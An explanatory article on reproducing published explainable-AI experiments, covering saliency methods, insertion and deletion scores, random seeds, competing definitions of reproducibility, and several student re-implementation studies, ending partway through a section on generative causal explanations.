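# Reproducing published explainable-AI experiments: missing details, few random seeds and what student re-implementations can show

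## Explainable-AI experiments and what it means to reproduce one

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. The model is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training on example data. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, so they can't be looked up afterwards. An explanation method offers a partial substitute. For a photograph that the network labels "goldfish", the method may produce a saliency map, an image that marks how much each region of the photograph counted towards that label.

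A typical explainable-AI paper proposes a new method and reports an experiment that supports it. The experiment needs a trained model to explain, an explanation method, and a metric that turns explanations into a number. A table then compares the new method's result with that of a baseline, which may be an older method or the same model without the new component. Reproducing the experiment means getting the same table, or one close to it.

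Some papers have no such table. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, cite a count of roughly 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, one in three of which relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. If a paper reports only a few attractive saliency maps, a re-implementer can check the results only by eye.

### Explaining a finished model

Post-hoc explanations are computed for a model that is already trained. Three post-hoc methods for images, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, appear often, either as the method under test or as the baseline.

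*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure with no random steps that starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids whose values show where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how much the score of the chosen class would change with each value in each map (the gradient) and averages these gradients to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero (ReLU), which gives L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th map and αₖ its weight. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network, which software stretches to the size of the photograph.

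LIME needs no access to the network's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the network's output for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and limiting how many patches the model can use. Patches with large coefficients count as important. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME explanations.

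Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, also use only the network's inputs and outputs. They make a mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros at random, enlarging it smoothly to cover the image, and shifting it by a random amount. They then multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some areas. They repeat this 4,000 times for the VGG16 network and 8,000 times for the deeper ResNet50. The saliency map is an average of all the masks, each weighted by the class probability the network gave the masked image. A pixel scores high if the network tended to give the class a high probability when that pixel was visible.

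Rebuilding a post-hoc experiment can take fairly little work. It requires the same trained model, the explanation code with its settings (layer, number of masks, patch size) and the metric. The model can often be downloaded rather than trained. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, took their networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from a public repository.

### Methods that require training

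A training-time method changes how the model is trained so that its explanations improve, and an ordinary post-hoc method such as Grad-CAM then draws the maps. LICO (Lei and colleagues, 2023), for example, adds two terms to the training objective that pull the network's image features towards text features derived from the class names. *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues, 2024), by a mostly student team at the University of Amsterdam, calls such methods "active" and post-hoc ones "passive". Anyone reproducing an active method has to train at least two networks per dataset, one with the method and one without it, and any mistake in the training setup can affect the explanation scores.

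An explanation method can also change the model's accuracy. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, requires changing the model's architecture and retraining it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that VGG-16 modified for CAM had a classification error of 33.40% on ImageNet, compared with 30.38% for the unmodified network.

Some explainers are themselves neural networks. FastSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features by averaging what each feature adds to combinations of the others. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a separate network that outputs the estimates in a single pass. A re-implementer has to train this network first, which can be slow and difficult. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which used FastSHAP only as a baseline, reports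 that the optimisation was unstable for a language model. After an extensive search for workable settings, the explainer still took three days to converge on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answer, whereas a saliency map only marks which inputs mattered. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Another is circuit discovery, the search for the components that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a candidate circuit by switching components off or swapping their activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that many extracted features may play no causal role and that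 a circuit may capture only part of the computation.

Here the re-implementer needs the exact weights of the original model, since a retrained copy may be organized differently inside. They also need the data that produced the recorded activity, and details of the autoencoder's training and of each intervention. These families overlap, though. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies sparse autoencoders as post-hoc analysis because they approximate the activity of a finished model.

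### Insertion and deletion scores

A saliency map is an image, so it must be scored numerically before it can be reported in a results table. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores along with RISE, and both are now widely used.

For the deletion score, the program ranks the pixels by the saliency map and removes them in batches, most important first, until none are left. After each batch, it records the probability that the network still gives to the class. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the pixels ranked highest are the ones the network relies on, the probability drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance, and a larger area is better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Some papers add an "overall"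 score, insertion minus deletion.

Suppose an image consists of five equal blocks, and the program deletes them one at a time (the probabilities are invented):

| Share of image removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "goldfish" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each step contributes a strip 0.2 wide, whose height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The first strip has area 0.2 × (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.14, and the others have areas 0.07, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.01. The deletion score is their sum, 0.265. A worse map of the same image, which puts the unimportant blocks first, might give probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, for a deletion score of 0.605.

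Papers can still differ in how they apply this simple recipe. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) defines the scores as a plain average of the probabilities after each step, which turns the 0.265 above into 0.18. The gap shrinks as the steps get finer and hardly matters with a few hundred. The starting image matters more. The same paper describes insertion as adding pixels to a blank image, while Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred one, because the network can mistake a hard-edged patch on a plain background for something else, such as an oval patch for a balloon. They also note that the blurred start raises the scores of every method. Two tables can therefore both report "insertion" scores that are not comparable. There is a separate dispute about whether either score measures what people want from an explanation.

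### Rerunning, re-implementing and testing elsewhere

There are three different ways to check a published table. The easiest is to rerun the original code on the original data. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code.

Re-implementation means writing all or part of the code anew from the paper's description. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, see significant value in this even when the original code is public, because that code may be wrong. The new code may also be wrong. In practice, a reproduction can combine existing code with new code. Fletcher and colleagues found the public LICO code incomplete, so they kept what was there and wrote the training loop, one of the two added training terms, and the insertion and deletion metrics.

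The remaining task is to test the claim on data or models that the original paper did not use. Success would extend the claim to those cases, but the paper's reported results may still be correct if the test fails.

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom "reproducing" meant running the same software on the same data and "replicating" meant writing new software from the description. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, used the two words the opposite way round until it swapped them, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced. The US National Academies, whose definitions are summarised in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals'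 Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), reserve "replicability" for studies that collect new data. Pineau and colleagues do much the same and classify re-implementation as "robust".

| Whose definition | Authors' code, same data | New code, same data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout | reproducing | replicating | – |
| ACM until May 2020 | replicated | reproduced | – |
| ACM since then | reproduced | replicated | – |
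| US National Academies | reproducibility | – | replicability |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust | replicable (generalisable if the code is new too) |

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions of reproducibility from six contexts and concludes that they are "not compatible with each other". A reader therefore learns little from the word "reproduced" in a title. In the broad sense, a reproduction is any attempt by other people to obtain a paper's result, and the reader still has to find out whether they ran the authors' code or wrote their own.

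### Seeds, means and standard deviations

Even a perfect re-implementation will rarely match the published number exactly, because these experiments involve random choices. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The training seed determines the random choices made in training a model, such as its initial weights and the order of the data. The explainer seed determines the random choices made in explaining a model that is already trained, such as which patches LIME greys out or which masks RISE samples.

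Repeating a run with new seeds gives slightly different scores. The mean is their average, and the standard deviation measures how far they typically lie from it. For example, insertion scores of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75 have a mean of 0.73, and their differences from it are −0.02, 0 and 0.02. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0008. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.0004, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.02. A paper would report the result as 0.73 ± 0.02.

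Three rows from the ImageNet results of Petsiuk and colleagues, for ResNet50, show how such figures appear in a real table:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 |

The ± is the standard deviation of three RISE runs on the same downloaded network, so it covers only the explainer seed. It is unknown how much RISE's score of 0.7267 would change if ResNet50 were trained again from scratch. The LIME row has no ±, although LIME also draws random samples. On ResNet50, the gap between the two methods is much larger than RISE's standard deviation. On VGG16, the deletion scores are 0.0980 ± 0.0025 for RISE and 0.1014 for LIME. That gap is only slightly larger than RISE's standard deviation, so a standard deviation for LIME would have been useful.

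### Why an explanation is harder to reproduce than an accuracy figure

Retraining an image classifier produces a different model each time, but researchers can check every model's accuracy against the same labels. In an explanation experiment, the model also varies between runs, the explanation method may add further variation, and there is seldom a known correct explanation to compare the results with.

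Rawal and colleagues point out that updating a model's weights typically changes its explanations, and that explanation methods give contradictory results even for a single prediction of a single model. In their example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, treats the patient's body-mass index as evidence against the diagnosis, while integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients, treats it as evidence in favour. There is no ground truth for checking which explanation is correct.

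Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known correct explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a network may recognise cows by the grass around them. A saliency map that marks the grass would then be right about the network but would be marked wrong if compared with a box that a person drew around the cow. To avoid this problem, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) proposes constructing artificial test cases with a known correct explanation, which ImageNet photographs lack.

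A student whose retrained network scores ten points below the published accuracy knows that something is wrong. If the accuracy matches but the saliency maps look different, the explanation code may have a bug, or the code may be correct and the retrained network may have learned to use different pixels.

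## Claims, success criteria and the inference from a failed re-implementation

Before reporting that a result "did not reproduce", a re-implementer has to identify the result, usually by breaking the paper into claims. A claim is one testable statement, made up of a method, a baseline, a dataset, a metric, and a direction or size of effect. It also has a scope, which is the set of models and data for which the authors make it.

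Take CartoonX, a post-hoc method that Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, proposed for image networks. The program rewrites a photograph as wavelet coefficients, numbers that each describe a patch of brightness or an edge at one position and scale. It then looks for a mask s, with a value between 0 and 1 for every coefficient, that minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

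Here D(s) is the distortion, the average change in the network's output when random noise replaces the masked-out coefficients. The second term adds up the mask values, so it penalises keeping many coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The explanation is the image reconstructed from the coefficients that remain. A sharp edge takes more coefficients to represent than a smooth area, so an edge should remain only if the network's output depends on it.

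In their abstract, Kolek and colleagues write that CartoonX achieves lower distortion with fewer coefficients than state-of-the-art methods. As a claim, this breaks down as follows:

| Part of the claim | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Method | CartoonX with 2,000 optimisation steps, 64 noise samples per step and a named wavelet type |
| Baseline | Pixel RDE (the same search on pixels instead of wavelets) and established methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME |
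| Dataset | 100 random ImageNet photographs, with downloadable networks |
| Metric | Change in the output probabilities when the most relevant coefficients stay and noise replaces the rest |
| Direction | Lower distortion, above all when few coefficients stay |
| Size | None stated; the evidence is a set of curves |
| Scope | "Model-agnostic" in the abstract, "differentiable models" in the limitations |

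Kolek and colleagues don't say how much better CartoonX is, so a re-implementation can contradict this claim only by finding that CartoonX does no better than a baseline. It is less clear which models the claim covers. The search for the mask follows gradients, which a decision tree, for example, doesn't have, so a failure on decision trees would contradict the abstract but be consistent with the paper's stated limitations.

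### Numbers, directions, rankings and general statements

A success criterion is a rule, fixed before the runs, for what result counts as reproducing a claim. The right rule depends on what the re-implementer wants to reproduce. The example here is the set of ResNet50 insertion scores from Petsiuk and colleagues, in which RISE ranks first, LIME second and Grad-CAM third. The thresholds below are illustrative. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

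| Target | Example | Possible success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A number | RISE scores 0.7267 | The new mean lies within 0.01 of 0.7267 |
| A direction | RISE beats LIME | The 95% confidence interval for RISE minus LIME lies above zero |
| A ranking | RISE, then LIME, then Grad-CAM | Each neighbouring pair passes the direction test |
| A general statement | RISE explains image classifiers better than LIME | The direction test passes on at least four of five networks chosen in advance |

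The same run can pass one test and fail another. If a re-implementation gave 0.68 for RISE and 0.65 for LIME, both scores would be far from the published ones, but the gap of 0.03 would be almost the same. That would suggest a difference that affects both methods equally, such as a different way of blurring the starting image. Rankings can also fail to reproduce for trivial reasons. Grad-CAM and LIME had almost equal deletion scores on the same network, so a re-implementation that swapped them would not contradict anything Petsiuk and colleagues argued for.

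The direction of an effect is often too easy to reproduce, because a gain of 0.001 counts as success if the runs are precise enough. Re-implementers can guard against this by requiring a minimum size, for instance half the published gain. General claims are the hardest to test, and they are usually what readers remember from a paper. Nobody can test every network, so re-implementers have to specify a sample of networks and how many failures they will accept.

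### The CartoonX reproduction

Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, took three claims from the CartoonX paper and used about 38 hours of computing on a single GPU.

| Claim | What they ran | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CartoonX extracts the relevant piecewise smooth parts of an image, which people find easier to interpret | The authors' public code | Supported: the images are piecewise smooth and most "give valuable insights" |
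| It achieves lower distortion with fewer coefficients than other methods | Their own code, since none was public for this experiment | Supported: most experiments reproduced, and the claim held in the rest |
| It is model-agnostic | The same experiments on a Vision Transformer, a different type of image network | Supported: quality almost matches that on the original type |

For the distortion claim, Dubbeldam and colleagues evidently accepted a result in the claimed direction when they could not reproduce the exact one, which is reasonable because the claim states no size. Their findings on the other two claims support less than those claims say. Piecewise smoothness follows almost automatically from the wavelets, while "easier to interpret" is a claim about people, and the reported support for it is the team's own impression of the images. A Vision Transformer is also differentiable, so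 the third test shows that CartoonX works on one more kind of neural network but does not test it on models without gradients.

Patra, Taslimi and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of "CartoonX"*, also listed three claims from the paper, but their set was different: that CartoonX extracts visual explanations, that it reveals piecewise smooth regions where earlier methods pick out scattered pixels, and that it achieves lower distortion. Their list omits model-agnosticism, so "all three claims reproduced" could mean different things in two reports on the same paper.

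### The label-free reproductions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, deal with networks that have no classes to predict. An encoder, for example, turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and nobody knows what any single number stands for. Most post-hoc methods need one output value to explain, such as the probability of "goldfish", and an encoder offers no obvious choice. Crabbé and van der Schaar construct one:

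g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

The program computes the dot product of the original image's representation, f(x), and an altered image's representation, f(x̃). This is a single number, so an existing method such as integrated gradients can score the pixels by their effect on it. The paper also scores training examples by their importance for a representation, and uses both kinds of score to compare networks trained on different tasks. Its last experiment is on disentangled variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose training encourages each unit of the representation to track one factor of the data, such as shape or position.

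Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, list four claims and split most of them further. The four students, at the University of Amsterdam, reran the original work with its authors' code after making a few small repairs.

| Claim | What they ran | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pixel scores find the features that matter | Masked the top-ranked features and measured how far the representation moved, on digits (MNIST), heartbeats (ECG5000) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Partly reproduced: on CIFAR-10 the methods did not beat masking random pixels |
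| The example scores find the training examples that matter | Checked how often top-ranked examples share the test item's label, on the same datasets | Reproduced |
| Saliency maps of single VAE units are hard to interpret, and more disentanglement does not help | Correlated the maps of different units at three strengths of disentanglement | Reproduced |
| Networks trained on different tasks give different explanations | Correlated their scores: 0.32 to 0.44 for pixels, 0.06 to 0.13 for examples | Reproduced |

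Splitting the first claim into parts helped locate the failure on CIFAR-10. One part was that masking the top few features moves the representation sharply, and another was that it moves the representation further than masking random features does. Only the comparison with random pixels failed, and a single verdict on "feature importance works" would not have shown this.

Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, a second Amsterdam team, used the same code and also got CIFAR-10 curves unlike the published ones, but they judged the claim to hold. They report in their results section that integrated gradients and a second method, Gradient Shap, beat random pixels. They write in their discussion that all three methods did, and in their account of the correspondence with the authors that only integrated gradients "truly matched" the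 original. Each team trained its own network, so the curves may really have differed. But a rule written down beforehand, such as "all three methods must beat random pixels when 10% of the image is masked", would have given each team one clear answer.

The criterion for the VAE claim has another weakness, which is that noise alone can satisfy it. The claim is that the saliency maps of different units do not become less alike as disentanglement increases. Langezaal and colleagues would have counted it as reproduced if the correlation did not fall, and in most of their runs it rose. However, their plots differed a good deal from the published ones, with wide margins of uncertainty, and they admit that drawing a specific conclusion from them "might be unproductive". A stricter criterion would require the confidence interval to rule out a fall of more than, say, 0.1.

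Two further teams worked on the same paper. Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, listed five claims, compared the original code with the paper, reran all the experiments and called the results reproducible. Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study*, published a fourth report. At least three of the four teams started from the same code, so their agreement is good evidence that the code gives these results but much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

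### From "we found no gain" to "the claim does not hold"

Sometimes the result fails to appear at all. Fletcher and colleagues, for instance, were mostly unable to reproduce the LICO results. To get from there to a verdict on the paper takes an argument with four premises:

The re-implementation found no gain.

1. It carried out the method that the paper describes.
2. The difference from the published result is not chance.
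3. The setting is one that the claim covers.
4. The metric measures the property that the claim is about.

So the claim does not hold.

If re-implementers get the method wrong, they have tested a different method, and its failure is not evidence about the published one. The paper itself may have caused the mistake. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found an erroneous equation and too little detail in the paper they re-implemented, though they got similar results except for how the heatmaps looked. Wrong code can also produce a false success. If a bug gives the baseline fewer training steps than the new method, the new method will look better even if it does nothing.

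If a paper reports a gain of two points and the re-implementation finds zero, give or take three, the true gain could still be two. In that case, the experiment was too small to detect it. A lucky pair of runs can also appear to confirm a gain that does not exist.

Whether a paper's claim covers the setting of a re-implementation often depends on how broadly one reads the paper. Pariza and colleagues extended the label-free scores to a network of academic citations, where two of the four parts of the first claim failed. Crabbé and van der Schaar had tested only images and time series, but they describe their framework as general. The citation result is evidence against that general statement, but not against the experiments they reported. Pariza and colleagues also retrained the VAEs with an added penalty that smooths the pixel scores, and found that more disentanglement then did make the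 maps less alike. They call the VAE claim "not reproducible" for these models, but the original VAEs had no such penalty, so it would be more accurate to say that they found a limit to the claim. Successful re-implementations need the same care, since a gain on small images of digits is weak support for a claim about ImageNet.

The premise about the metric matters only if the claim goes beyond the metric. "This method raises the insertion score" is a claim about the score itself, so a careful run that finds no increase directly contradicts it. The score is evidence about the claim "This method gives more faithful explanations" only if insertion tracks faithfulness. If it does not, neither a failed nor a successful reproduction settles whether the explanations are more faithful.

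A successful reproduction may settle little, as CartoonX shows. The program searches for a mask with low distortion under a certain kind of noise, and Kolek and colleagues then scored it by distortion under the same kind of noise. Grad-CAM and LIME do not optimise that quantity, so it is unsurprising that CartoonX scores better and that this result reproduces. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, point out that the first paper had not compared CartoonX with smooth pixel masks, an existing method with a similar aim. Rerunning the original comparison could not have revealed this omission. The researchers see no clear advantage for CartoonX over smooth pixel masks and find that it leaves blurry areas that are hard to interpret. They were introducing a successor and had a reason to stress the flaws, but three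 of them had also written the CartoonX paper.

Even if all four premises are true, what a failed re-implementation shows depends on what the paper claimed. One solid failure refutes the claim that a method is always better, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that the method is usually better, which has to be tested on a sample of settings.

### How much one failure should change a reader's mind

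In practice nobody is certain that the premises are true, so a failed re-implementation makes a claim less probable without refuting it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 500 of 1,000 published claims of a gain are real (a prior probability of 0.5). If a gain is real, a re-implementation finds it with probability 0.6 and misses it with probability 0.4 because of bugs, bad luck or an unsuitable setting. If there is no gain, it finds one by mistake with probability 0.1.

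| | Real gain | No gain | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| After one failure | 200 | 450 | 0.31 |
| After two independent failures | 80 | 405 | 0.16 |
| After one success | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |

With these numbers, a success moves the probability further than a failure does, because re-implementers miss real gains much more often than they find false ones. This result depends on the false-success rate of 0.1. People tend to look hard for bugs when the gain is missing and to stop looking once it appears, which lets more false gains through. If that rate were 0.3, a success would raise the probability to only 0.67.

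The second failure is this informative because the two teams made their mistakes independently. If the second team instead copied the first team's code, or guessed the same missing setting in the same way, it would also miss most of the 200 real gains that the first team missed. If it failed on 180 of those 200 and on 430 of the 450 false claims, the share of real gains among the claims that failed twice would be 0.30, compared with 0.31 after one failure.

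A single careful attempt can be stronger evidence than two less reliable ones. If a re-implementation finds 90% of real gains, the claims that fail once include 50 real ones and 450 false ones, so the probability that a failed claim is real is 0.10. The conclusion also depends on the reader's prior. Someone who started at 0.8 would still give the claim a probability of 0.64 after one ordinary failure, and could reasonably go on believing the result.

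### "The re-implementers made a mistake"

This is the usual objection from authors, and it is often fair. It amounts to denying the first premise. In the example, they are arguing that the re-implementers' chance of finding a real gain was well below 0.6. If that chance were 0.2, a failure would lower the probability only from 0.50 to 0.47.

Re-implementers can use control runs to narrow down the cause of a failure. If their baseline matches the published one, the data, training setup and metric are probably right, so any error is probably in the part specific to the new method. If the authors have released a trained network, re-implementers can evaluate it with their own metric code. If it gets the published score, the metric code works and the error is more likely in the training. Where the paper leaves a setting open, they can try a range of plausible values. If the published gain appears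 at none of them, one bad guess is less likely to explain the failure. Asking the authors before publishing also helps. Dubbeldam and colleagues asked about unclear settings for CartoonX and got answers to most of their questions.

When a re-implementation fails, the original authors can help by naming the specific mistake they suspect. Re-implementers can check in an afternoon whether they normalised the features in the wrong place, but they can't test a claim that there must be a bug somewhere. If the gain appears after the correction, the authors were right about the method, though the paper may still have left out an important detail.

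When the two Amsterdam teams asked about CIFAR-10, the label-free authors suggested that different weights in SimCLR, the network used in that experiment, had caused the discrepancy. This could be tested by retraining SimCLR from several starting points and checking whether any of the results match the published curve, but Pariza and colleagues had no time left to try. If the explanation is right, the published curve is genuine but holds only for some trained copies of the network, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes.

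## Missing details and mismatches between paper and code

Re-implementers can rarely be sure from the paper alone that they have built the published method. A working program contains hundreds of small decisions, and a conference paper has a page limit, so they have to guess the ones it leaves out.

### Kinds of gap

Some gaps are in the text itself, such as a wrong index in an equation or a claim that rests on an undefined term. SubgraphX explains the output of a graph network (a neural network whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges) by searching for the part of the graph that matters most. The SubgraphX paper described the method's computing cost as "reasonable" without defining the word. To test this claim, Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, defined it as at most ten times the running time of GNNExplainer, an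 older method. They measured about seven times, which would have counted against the claim if they had set the limit at five.

Papers also leave out how the code prepares its inputs and scales its outputs. A saliency map is a grid of numbers displayed with a chosen colour scale, and a scale that isn't centred on zero can make negative values look positive.

Papers often give hyperparameters, the settings chosen by researchers rather than learned by the network, only by citing another paper. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) takes its experimental setup from the GNNExplainer paper, so a reader needs both. When a third team builds on the second, the reader has another paper to check. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) applies Luo's method, PGExplainer, to three datasets.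 It changes the number of training passes, the learning rate and three other settings for one dataset, and uses a different team's implementation for another. An appendix lists these changes, which a citation of PGExplainer alone would not have revealed.

Such settings can determine whether a method works at all. GNNBoundary generates graphs near the point where a network switches from one class to another. Bertrand and colleagues, in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, confirmed that it beats its baseline, but had to tune it intensively to make it converge. Chatupanyachotikul and colleagues, in their own *[RE] GNNBoundary*, also found it highly sensitive to hyperparameters.

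Sometimes part of the code is missing, as Fletcher and colleagues found with LICO. The public code for GLGExplainer, the method of Azzolin and colleagues, loads stored PGExplainer explanations but lacks the program that computed them, so anyone who wants to try the method on new data has to rebuild this first stage. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reports largely consistent results from the public code, after a check with the original authors.

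The last kind of gap is the hardest to notice, because the code runs but does something other than what the text describes. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in a widely used library, where GNNExplainer attaches masks to the network it explains and leaves them there when it finishes. The masks block the path that gradient-based explainers need, so a gradient method run afterwards on the same network breaks without an error message. Giving each explainer a fresh copy of the network fixes the problem.

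### "Why Not Other Classes?"

Wang and Wang (2022), in *"Why Not Other Classes?"*, wanted to explain why a network chose one class over its close rivals. An image classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written y. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities p that add up to 1. Ordinary gradient explanations start from the logit of the chosen class t. The weighted contrastive explanation subtracts the explanations of the other classes:

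φᵗ(weighted) = φᵗ − Σ αₛφˢ, with αₛ = exp(yₛ) / Σ exp(yₖ)

Both sums leave out class t. If the logits are 2 for goldfish, 1 for carp and 0 for teapot, the weights for the goldfish map are 0.73 for carp and 0.27 for teapot. The goldfish map therefore loses most of what it shares with the carp map.

Eriksson and colleagues, three students at KTH in Stockholm, wrote their own code for this method. In the first experiment they rebuilt, they shifted the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction given by an explanation and recorded how the logit, the probability and the accuracy changed. They tested nine downloaded networks and four explanations: the plain gradient, the weighted version, and two simpler contrasts, one with the mean of the other classes and one with the strongest other class ("max").

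The published equations for the nudging had errors in the clamping, which keeps pixels within bounds, and in the indexing of the iterations. The corrected version, with η for the step size, is:

xⁿ⁺¹ ← xⁿ + η · sign(φᵗ(xⁿ))

xⁿ⁺¹ ← clamp(xⁿ⁺¹, max(x⁰ − ε, 0), min(x⁰ + ε, 1))

Here x⁰ is the original image, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and η is ε divided by the number of iterations. Eriksson and colleagues don't explain how they found the errors. They also don't show what the uncorrected equations would have produced, so the effect of this correction alone is unknown.

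The text also gave ε as 0.001, but the students learned by writing to Wang and Wang that they had used 0.003. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, these are changes of about a quarter and three quarters of one level. The students ran the experiment with both values and published both sets of curves. With 0.003, they got the published pattern, in which the weighted and max explanations raised the probability and the accuracy, while the plain and mean explanations raised the logit. The exact numbers differed, which the students attributed to newer versions of the downloaded weights.

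Unsurprisingly, this result survived the many discrepancies. For gradients, the weighted explanation points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability, so a small step along it must raise the probability. Eriksson and colleagues similarly call the results "very expected". The errors would have been much more likely to undermine a claim that depended on a delicate balance between settings.

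The second experiment used a VGG-16 network trained further on photographs of birds. Wang and Wang gave neither a link to working code nor the training details. The students found some of the training code in a repository and learned from it that the network was a variant with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer during training. The paper doesn't mention this, and the results differ with and without batch normalisation.

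This experiment keeps only the regions that an explanation marks as positive, blurs the rest, and measures how the probability splits between the two most likely classes. In the reproduction, the second class started with a share of 0.288. Keeping its positive Grad-CAM regions raised this to 0.461 with the ordinary explanation and 0.759 with the weighted one. The students judged their table very similar to the published one.

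The students could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Their own had far larger negative areas, and in every image they selected, ordinary Grad-CAM without its usual removal of negative values gave more negative area than positive. Wang and Wang claim the opposite for non-contrastive methods in an appendix. The students suspected that the two teams drew the maps differently, but Wang and Wang had not described their procedure. It would have been better to publish the share of pixels with negative values, since it doesn't depend on the colours.

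Re-implementers also make mistakes when they write up their methods. Eriksson and colleagues describe the "mean" contrast as an average over classes, but their formula adds up the other classes' gradients without dividing by the number of those classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, anyone who programmed that formula would subtract almost 1,000 times too much. They later say that the other classes enter with a "tiny scaling factor", which indicates that the description is right and the formula is wrong.

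### Generative causal explanations

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, explain a classifier by training a second network to generate images like those it sees. The second network is a variational autoencoder with two groups of internal factors. The K factors called α should change the classifier's decision, and the L factors called β should change only the style. For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, an α factor might close the loops of the digit while a β factor makes it slant. Training maximises

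C(α, Y) + λ · D

where C measures how strongly the α factors influence the classifier's output Y, D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data, and λ sets the balance.

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt this as a course project at the University of Amsterdam. The original repository didn't run at first, because imports were missing or renamed and some file paths existed only on the original computer. The students wrote nearly all the code from scratch, using the published values of K, L and λ. About two weeks after they started, the original authors released a repaired version, which the students used as a reference for debugging.

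The largest gap was Algorithm 1, the procedure for choosing K, L and λ. The repository had no code for it, and the description relied on words such as "plateaus" and "approaches". Verhoeven and colleagues decided that a value plateaus when the next step reverses its trend, and that it approaches a target when it comes within a certain percentage of it or is closer to it than the next value is. Their version needed three new settings: the percentage, the starting value of λ and the factor by which λ grows.

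| For the classifier of 3s and 8s | K | L | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 1 | 7 | 0.05 |
| The students' version of Algorithm 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.001 |

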